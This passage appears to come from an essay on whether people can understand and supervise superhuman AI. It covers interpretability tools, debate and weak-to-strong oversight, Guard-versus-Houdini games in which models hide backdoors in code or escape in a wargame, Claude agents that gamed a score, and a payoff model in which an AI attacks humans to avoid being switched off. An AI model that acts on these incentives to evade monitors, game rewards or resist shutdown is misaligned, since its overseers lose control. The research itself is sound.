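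Professional Go players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

The program that grades the moves resembles the ones that players study, so a player who memorised the openings it rates highest would score better without understanding them. The rise in new moves is some evidence against memorisation, but a player may be the first to try a move in a tournament after seeing a program recommend it at home. The programs' influence is also hard to separate from other changes in training, because professionals everywhere gained access to them within a few years.

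Still, professionals cannot consult a program during an official game, so they had to rely on what they had learned. This partly meets the test of whether a learner can handle a new case without the machine. The players remained far weaker than the programs, so people can learn a good deal from a stronger mind without coming close to matching it.

### A proof that people can check before they understand it

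On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

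Nobody has to understand the argument to check it. A small, trusted program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People need to read only the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions, to make sure the computer has checked the claim they care about. The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes further checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein, which confirmed the original theorem, an extension of it to a wider family of functions, and a version of the proof that appeared on 25 November and has only 76,000 lines.

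A person who read one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need more than 23 years to read the original proof's 17 million lines, but a little over five weeks to read the 76,000 lines of the shorter version. If somebody finds a better way to write a proof, as happened here in five days, a proof that was nearly impossible to understand in the time available can become feasible to understand.

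A person could read every line of the proof and still not understand it. The child in Edward's chess example knew every piece and every rule but could not understand why a player had resigned. A mathematician who understands a proof can explain its main idea, why the obvious approaches fail, and where else the idea might work.

Levent Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He understood the general direction well enough to steer, but was not leading at the end. The checks by Rubinstein and the Lean community establish that the proof is correct, but they don't show whether people have absorbed its ideas. Two weeks is also very little time for mathematicians to learn a major proof, so any difficulty they had in early December would show only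 that they did not understand it yet.

People have had more time to study an earlier result. Pierucci and colleagues describe how an internal OpenAI model disproved a long-standing conjecture connected with Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked and analysed the argument, and nine of them published remarks on it. Specialists were able to discuss the machine's argument among themselves.

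Mathematics is unusually easy to check, because a short statement can fix exactly what counts as success. There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a plan for an economy. Pierucci and colleagues compare the general problem with *Roadside Picnic*, a novel by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky in which people find objects left by alien visitors and can use some of them without knowing how they work or what they were for. The Riemann proof is less mysterious than those objects, since everyone knows what it proves.

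### Turning activations into sentences

A teacher who knew what a model was computing would not have to work backwards from its moves or proofs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to translate a language model's activations directly into English. The system's two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone.

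You could test a description of a picture in the same way. You describe the picture by telephone to someone who has never seen it, that person draws it, and a third person compares the drawing with the original. A close match means that your words carried most of the information. The score for an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average earns 0, and perfect reconstruction earns 1. The two parts train together to raise this score. According to Anthropic, where the researchers work, the early explanations offer little insight but become more informative as reconstruction improves. The final scores lie between 0.6 and 0.8.

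The explanations have helped solve real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the explanations had referred to Russian well before the reply, as if the person writing were a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

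The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects behaviour. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", they edited the explanation to describe a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, with the model ending its line in "mouse" or "house" instead. In another test, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers more common. The edit did not mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the rule.

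Because both parts are language models, they might develop a private code that people mistake for ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

False statements are a more serious problem. An explanation of a text about a Korean dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. General themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Researchers can catch mistakes about the text by reading it, but they have no such check on claims about what the model has concluded, which is what they most want to know.

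A score of 0.7 also leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be unimportant detail, some may be information the verbalizer could have described but did not, and some may be impossible to put into words, a possibility that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise. The score does not show how much of each there is. The verbalizer always produces human language, and its training starts with summaries that another Claude model wrote. If an activation contained a distinction with no human name, the verbalizer would produce the nearest familiar words, and the only sign of the error might be a slightly worse reconstruction.

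### Words that a model is ready to say

The Jacobian lens takes a different approach. It identifies the words that an activation makes a model more likely to use, either at once or later. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measure how a small change to the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, and average the effect over 1,000 texts:

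J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer.

Multiplying an activation by J estimates the activation's usual effect on the final layer. The model's ordinary output step then turns that estimate into a ranked list of words. J is averaged across texts because a word might follow in one text for reasons peculiar to that text, and the researchers want to find what the activation makes the model likely to say in general.

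In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "orange", although the model wrote nothing about fruit. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". They could also change what the model reported. When they asked it to think of a sport and then replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby".

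The researchers use the name J-space for the patterns that the lens finds. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations, and even for a single concept, about 93 per cent of the model's representation typically lies outside it. Yet the part inside has most of the influence over what the model can report. When the researchers replaced that part of one concept's representation with the corresponding part of another's, the new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the part outside.

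Many features outside the J-space keep track of grammar and other routine matters, so it would be a mistake to conclude that nine-tenths of the model is alien. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the J-space pattern for Spanish with the one for French. The model then named French as the passage's language, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic reports that in a broader test, Claude could still hold a normal conversation without its J-space but lost its more complex reasoning.

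People also use a lot of information they cannot report, such as whatever keeps them upright when they walk. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find several close similarities between the J-space and the human global workspace, which one theory describes as the brain activity available for report and reasoning. They also discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website that reproduces a small example on an open model, points out that none of this settles whether Claude has experiences.

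Information can be outside a model's reportable thoughts and still be easy for people to understand. For example, a language model that writes text of a fixed width has to know when to start a new line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in the line as a position on a curved shape in its activations, and compares positions by twisting such shapes. The geometry is unfamiliar, but the quantity it represents is simple. In a similar task with Sonnet 4.5, no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens while the model simply continued the text, but they did appear when someone asked how long the line was.

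In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team is turning to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such translation tools on its working systems, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which may make these tools more necessary.

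### Could a model use a distinction that people cannot name?

Pierucci and colleagues ask what such translations might leave out. They divide the distinctions that a model represents and uses, M, into two groups that do not overlap:

M = H ∪ X.

H contains the distinctions that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. X contains the rest, which Pierucci and colleagues call xeno-representations. The equation does not show whether X contains anything.

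Pierucci and colleagues suspect that researchers mostly find familiar concepts inside models because they mostly look for them. A researcher who wants to locate deception, for example, begins with examples that people have labelled as deceptive. They recommend that researchers start from the model instead, finding a stable pattern and working out what it does before asking what it means. Schut and colleagues did something close to this when they looked for vectors that explained AlphaZero's choices without first naming the ideas.

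Pierucci and colleagues imagine a candidate, a pattern that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a piece of music that leads the listener to expect an ending and then withholds it, a legal exception that changes how a rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. The description "an expectation that someone has to revise" roughly fits all of these. But the model might be using a more exact relation that excludes many revised expectations and includes cases that people would never think to group with them.

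Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions. Wolpert pointed out that most real numbers have no description, and they extend this point to the set Z of all the internal states that a model could be in at some point in its processing. The states that have a given property form a subset of Z. If Z is infinite, it has more subsets than there are finite descriptions, so some properties have no finite description.

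The argument is valid, but real computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real model has a finite number of possible states, N, and 2^N possible properties. Someone could describe any property by listing the states that have it, though the list might be impossibly long. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge this and say the gap then becomes one of complexity.

Even a very small system has a gap of this kind. Ten light switches have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. If every set of settings counts as a property, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, or roughly 10³⁰⁸. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one property in 10¹⁶⁰ has a description that short. Almost all of these properties are arbitrary collections of settings that make no difference to anything, so the gap doesn't show that the switches use concepts beyond human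 understanding.

The infinite version is also difficult to apply to AI. A digital model consists of a file of numbers and a program that runs them, which together form a finite description of everything the model computes. No such model could therefore use a distinction that has no finite description. The file would not help anyone understand the model, so the serious question is whether a model uses distinctions whose descriptions are too long or too strange for people to grasp, which counting cannot answer.

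Training rewards a model for using any distinction that improves prediction, whether or not people have a name for it. Only experiments can show whether this produces any xeno-representations. Pierucci and colleagues' list of candidates, with names such as "echoid" and "xenofold", is hypothetical.

### What would show that a model does

Pierucci and colleagues propose three conditions for a candidate. Researchers must find the same pattern across different prompts and datasets. Changing the pattern must have specific effects on the model, beyond those of a random change of the same size, and these effects must appear again on new data. Attempts to interpret the pattern must give weak or inconsistent results while the pattern itself remains stable.

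A pattern that met all three conditions would be an important discovery, but it would show only that people had not understood it yet. The character counts in Claude might have met the conditions until Gurnee and colleagues worked out what the curved shapes represented.

Combining these conditions with the chess experiment would give a stronger test. If researchers found a pattern that reliably affects a model's behaviour, they could show the same few hundred examples to a new network and to groups of people, then ask both to predict which new inputs would activate the pattern. The people could take notes, talk to each other and have several months and more than one teacher. They would not be allowed to ask a program for the answers, because that would give them only a label for the pattern, as with Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". If the network predicted nearly every case correctly and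 the people still did no better than chance, this would be evidence of a distinction that people cannot learn.

The researchers would also need to rule out ordinary complexity. Most people would fail to learn a rule with 400 unrelated exceptions, even if each exception were easy to understand. So the same people should also try to learn an equally complicated distinction built from familiar concepts. If they learned this distinction but not the machine's, complexity would be a less likely explanation for the failure. The test could make a permanent limit more probable but couldn't prove one, because a better teacher might still succeed later.

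The closest result so far to a machine's idea that people can't learn is the chess concept about space, which AlphaZero's student could learn and a grandmaster apparently did not. One player and a handful of puzzles are far too few to support any conclusion about the limits of human thought. It would be easy to give more players many more examples.

Groups of AIs that train together may be another good place to look. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela, who first trained AI agents to communicate in human language and then rewarded them only for succeeding at a task. The agents' messages remained useful to them but drifted from ordinary language, because the reward didn't depend on whether people could understand them. Extra training on grammar and meaning could limit the drift.

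## Experiments with weaker judges supervising stronger AI

People may not need to learn a machine's ideas if they can judge its results. Methods for having a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI are called scalable oversight. The best-known method, debate, resembles Goldman's suggestion that a novice can learn something by watching two experts answer each other. Researchers have tested it since 2018, often with a weak language model as the judge.

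### Why judging can be easier than doing

Most people can't do a backflip, but they can tell whether someone else has landed one. They can therefore train a simulated robot to do one by rating its attempts, even if they can't describe the movements it needs.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ask what to do when people cannot judge the result either. If AlphaZero shows a beginner a Go move, the beginner cannot tell whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can reply, the first can answer, and so on until the game ends and the beginner can count the score.

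In a debate, two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them made the most useful true statements, and training rewards the winner. In one example, you ask where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. If each side always chooses its strongest reply, this one line of argument should be enough for you to judge, even though you never see everything that could matter about Alaska and Bali. This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, a question Irving and colleagues leave to experiments.

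### What a debate could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues also worked out which questions a debate could settle in an idealised case. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this program can answer only fairly easy questions. If an AI gives it an answer with evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Each further round of replies may let it settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow with the question's length, it can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

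Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For a trillion numbers, about forty rounds would be enough. The judge checks that Alice's figures add up and tests one number, without ever counting the primes.

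The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and argue perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Bob has to know which half is wrong, so he might have to count all the primes himself. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side might have to simulate an exponential number of steps, and designs debates that avoid this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should centre on learning, though it calls it tempting to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise an AI that solves PSPACE problems. Irving and colleagues offered their theorem only as an analogy.

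### Arguments too tangled to refute

A debater with limited computing power may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, a computer can quickly show that some very large numbers are not prime, even though nobody can find their factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime because it has no factors up to some point X and none between X and the number's square root. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to find a factor to say which.

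Long arguments make this worse. If one step in a hundred is false, a judge who checks a step at random will find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100. The judge cannot reject all long arguments, because some honest ones are just as long.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that this problem arose naturally in earlier experiments and proposes different rules. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each of these a probability. The prover then picks one of the probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. In the example, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of one half. If Alice does not know where the factors are either, she cannot reliably show that his figures are wrong, so she loses.

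Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computing. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its steps. The judge will reject a true claim that has no stable argument, so the method loses some true answers in order to avoid accepting false ones. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

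Under either set of rules, a debate has to end with a question that the judge can answer correctly. Debate could make up for a judge's lack of time or skill, but the theory does not help if the judge cannot understand the final question.

### Debates with real judges

Experiments from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were much weaker than today's. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories. Two copies of a language model had the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge saw only the arguments and some quotations that a program had checked against the story.

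| Judge's help | Human judges | Language models as judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% correct | 48% correct |
| One AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time | 78% | 54% |
| A debate between two AIs | 88% | 76% |

Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was made more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging because a superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive.

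But the judges may have done well mainly because the debaters showed them the right quotations. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Debate again helped most judges when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In mathematics, logic and other subjects where the judge had the same information as the debaters, a weaker judge did about as well, or only slightly worse, without a debate. The weakest judge gained nothing from debate even when the text was hidden. A judge apparently has to be fairly capable to benefit, which makes it less likely that debate would help people supervise a mind far more capable than their own.

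*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) helps explain these mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved programming and logic problems, a second model (the critic) said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Letting the models argue further made no measurable difference. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since a judge that cannot check a criticism has only the two models' conflicting claims to go on.

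In the newest test with people, judges again had no hidden text to rely on. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser did not improve it. Groups that combined their judgements by weighted voting did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Most weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain. The debates corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6 per cent is still low, since guessing would have been right half the time.

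Debate may be more useful for training an AI than for settling single questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model learned to solve mathematics problems, with the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as its reward. Without a critic, the judge increasingly approved the stronger model's wrong answers, and accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed high for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3 per cent. The method worked only when the critic had a word limit.

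Despite these results, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

People could also let an AI learn from their imperfect judgements and hope that it does better than its teachers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this by training a strong model on a weak model's answers, mistakes included. They measured the student's success as the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

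PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was a model about as capable as GPT-2. Encouraging GPT-4 to be confident in its answers raised this to nearly 80 per cent. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already know how to do a task, so the teacher only has to bring out this knowledge. But the results were poor for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. This is worrying because developers use such predictions to teach AIs what people want.

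This older experiment may also have been too easy. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do the tasks well, but there is no such text for an ability that no person has. Burns and colleagues add that future models may be better at imitating their supervisors, and so more likely to copy human mistakes than to correct them.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports a much higher figure for a pair of small models. Two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap in seven days of work on methods from earlier research. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97 per cent in five more days. Anthropic says in its technical account that the agents also found unexpected ways to game the score. The gains did not carry over to production models, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

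*Trust Functions* (2026) predicts which of the weak teacher's labels are reliable and discards the rest, with results close to those of training on correct answers. Learning to predict reliability requires a small set of correct answers, which people would not have for questions nobody can answer. The paper also finds that training a series of increasingly strong students works better than going straight from the weakest model to the strongest.

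### How oversight changes as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as an AI becomes more capable than its supervisor. They describe oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the Guard's supervision. Language models played both roles against one another, and each model received separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini. The difference between the two players' ratings gives the Guard's chance of winning, by the same formula as in chess. To measure general ability, they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

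Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some minimum, more ability does not help, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still could not play chess. Past that minimum, skill rises with ability. Eventually it stops rising, as it does once someone has mastered noughts and crosses. Models showed this pattern in a simple counting game. The researchers then fitted ratings for four games that resemble oversight more closely, and used them to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above it in general ability.

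| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | Both roles improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a deliberate hidden fault | Houdinis improve much faster than Guards | 10.0% |
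| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guards improve, Houdinis barely change | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other three games, but it also has a higher baseline. A judge who tossed a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time, while a Guard that acted at random would almost never win the other games. In all four, success generally falls as the gap widens, although in debate it cannot fall much below 50 per cent.

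The table gives estimates for gaps larger than any in the experiments. The models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, a maximum gap of 274 points. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a gap of 400 points and assumed that skill would not level off before then. The Houdinis were also ordinary models told to play a part, and an AI that writes a good story about escaping may not be able to carry out the escape.

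The trends may be more informative than the percentages. Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did in three games, so greater intelligence does not always favour the side trying to avoid supervision. The exception was the game of hiding faults in code, which is also the closest to work that companies already give to AI. More capable Houdinis did better in that game because they produced more programs that met its rules, but the faults in those programs were no harder for Guards to detect.

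### When small steps beat one large step

People could use a model they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that model to supervise the next. Each step is easier than supervising the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed. If ratings in both roles rise one point for each point of general ability, a chain of n equal steps succeeds with probability

P(n) = [1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400)]^(−n).

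Here g is the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and d is the gap between their ratings in the game.

In one of the examples in Engels and colleagues' paper, g is 500 and d is 300. The game therefore favours the Guard, which would have a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The formula gives these results:

| Number of steps | Guard's rating compared with Houdini's at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
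|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points lower | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points lower | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points higher | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 points higher | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best, but they help only a little. After that, the extra chances to fail outweigh the advantage of smaller gaps.

A chain can help much more if supervising is a lot easier than evading supervision. If g were 1,500 and d were 500, the Guard would have a 1,000-point advantage at equal ability, and a single step would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 93 per cent for a chain of eight. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, dividing the gap would make failure more likely. With g and d both at 500, one step succeeds about 5 per cent of the time and two steps less than 4 per cent. A plan to supervise superintelligence through a chain of AIs therefore depends on finding tasks that strongly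 favour the supervisor, and detecting hidden faults in code may not be one of them when the models are very capable.

The formula also assumes the steps are independent, but a mistake in one could make a mistake in the next more likely. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so nobody has yet seen a whole chain succeed or fail. People might also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If a chain succeeded 93 per cent of the time and any failure were permanent, the chance of getting through ten generations would be about 48 per cent.

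### When the judge lacks the concepts

In the experiments with hidden stories, the judge could have understood the story but wasn't allowed to read it, so a single quotation could settle the question. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. The later experiments that gave judges the whole problem tested a gap in skill or knowledge, which is closer to the difficulty of supervising a mind people cannot understand. But those experiments still used questions about programs, puzzles, mathematics and technology that people can explain to one another.

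Researchers also knew the correct answers, and needed them to calculate every success rate reported here. If only a superintelligence could answer a question, people could record how often the judge was convinced, but not how often the judge was right. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. Without the correct answers, the rising reward would have looked like progress.

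The person in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house could listen to two engineers debate whether a sketch of an air conditioner would work. One engineer could wet the householder's hand to show that evaporating water feels cold. The householder could judge that part of the argument without knowing any physics, and might begin to learn some. Debate could therefore help with ideas that people do not understand yet. But if the engineers disagreed about the electric motor and had nothing to demonstrate it with, the householder could only guess which of them to believe. Nobody has run an experiment in which the judge lacked the necessary concepts and could not acquire them during the debate.

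## Institutions that might work across the gap

People rely every day on institutions they do not understand. Few depositors could make sense of their bank's accounts, but their money is fairly safe because regulators can, and because the bank would rather obey the regulators than lose its licence. A similar arrangement might let people live with a superintelligence whose reasoning they could not judge. Whether it would work depends on how much the weaker party has to understand, who enforces the rules, and why the stronger party would comply.

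### Shared law instead of shared values

In a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should worry less about whether future robots have the right values and more about whether they obey a shared law. He compares this to choosing a country to live in. You would look for a place where you could prosper without fear of theft or violence, and you probably wouldn't consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, the best ones to have around would be productive, law-abiding and used to getting what they want by trade. Once they are vastly more capable, people would be like retirees who move abroad, with few skills to sell but able to live well on their property if the locals respected it.

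Hanson's plan requires very little understanding, because a retiree has to know what they own and where to complain, but not how the local economy works. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a later post on the same blog, he argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently, and that strangers need only be similar enough to use them.

Enforcement is harder. Hanson's condition is that the robots use the same law with people as among themselves. An AI that robbed people would then weaken the rules that protect its own property from other AIs. But AIs could agree on one law for themselves and another for everyone else. Human law, for example, treats dogs as property, and taking something from a dog doesn't weaken anyone's title to a house. A single superintelligence would have no equals to keep the peace with, so it would not need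 a law at all.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, objects that he overlooks what people hope to gain from shared values. Trading with the world economy is good, but it would be far better if the economy's main purpose were to please you. The difference would matter most to people with nothing to sell, because an AI that merely obeyed the law could let a penniless retiree starve.

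Law does have the advantage of not needing perfect citizens. Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that people should expect no more from a generally intelligent AI than from well-behaved people and trained animals, whose behaviour almost everyone finds acceptable almost all the time. The creativity and independence that make such an AI useful would also enable it to deceive and disobey. Courts can work with this standard now because society can still respond after a fraud or a dog bite, but the standard is too low for an agent that could abolish the courts in a single lapse.

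### Contracts and property for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can. Their aim is to protect humans, and their argument does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

Under present law an AI belongs to the company that built it. If its goals differ even partly from the company's, the company has good reason to retrain it or switch it off, and the AI has good reason to prevent this. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side can either attack the other, trying to disable it permanently, or leave it alone. The payoffs are arbitrary numbers, and only their order matters.

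| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

Whatever humans do, the AI gains by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they do not. Humans can reason the same way, so both attack and each gets 1,000, although peace would have given each 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI changes little, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to lose.

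Salib and Goldstein doubt that a law against mistreating AIs would solve this. Suppose exploiting an obedient AI is worth 5,000 in total, and the law makes humans leave the AI 1,500 of that. The AI then gets more by obeying than by fighting, and humans keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploiting the AI were worth only 3,999, no division would work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, and humans would have less than 3,000 left. The AI might also expect humans to repeal the law when it suited them. And if AIs were growing stronger every year, humans would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

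A contract can avoid these problems because both sides gain from it. An AI might sell people a cancer cure in return for computing time. A court can enforce a sale like this, but it could not enforce a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Salib and Goldstein hope that very many small bargains would make peace worth more than victory.

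A small extension of their game shows when this would happen. Suppose trade with people brings the AI a gain of g each year, and the AI values each year's gain 10 per cent less than the previous year's. All future trade is then worth

g + 0.9g + 0.81g + … = 10g,

and peace is worth 3,000 + 10g. A successful attack on peaceful humans still brings 5,000, so trade beats seizure if g is more than 200.

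| Situation | Yearly gain from trade | Value of peace to the AI | Value of seizure to the AI | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enforces contracts | 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 | Seizure |
| The AI needs people's work and goodwill | 300 | 6,000 | 5,000 | Trade |
| The AI needs people for very little | 50 | 3,500 | 5,000 | Seizure |
| The AI needs nothing from people and can take everything without loss | 0 | 3,000 | 6,000 | Seizure |
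| As above, but other AIs would defeat it and take all it has in 60% of attempts | 0 | 3,000 | 2,400 | Peace |

Even in the second row, the AI has to have some trust in people. If it thinks they will keep the peace with probability q, trading is worth 6,000q and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so trading is better only if q is more than one half. Salib and Goldstein argue that contract rights could make cooperation the best choice whatever the other side does, but in this example attacking is still better if people do not keep the peace. The AI also has to be patient. If it valued each year's gain 20 per cent less than the last, the same trade would be worth 1,500 instead of 3,000, and it would do better to attack.

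The third and fourth rows are the most worrying, because they describe an AI that no longer needs human labour or goodwill. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think. Suppose that in one hour an AI can do either research worth $10,000 or some bookkeeping that would take a person five hours. Although the AI is faster at bookkeeping, doing it would mean giving up $10,000 of research, so it would gain by hiring the person at any wage below $2,000 an hour.

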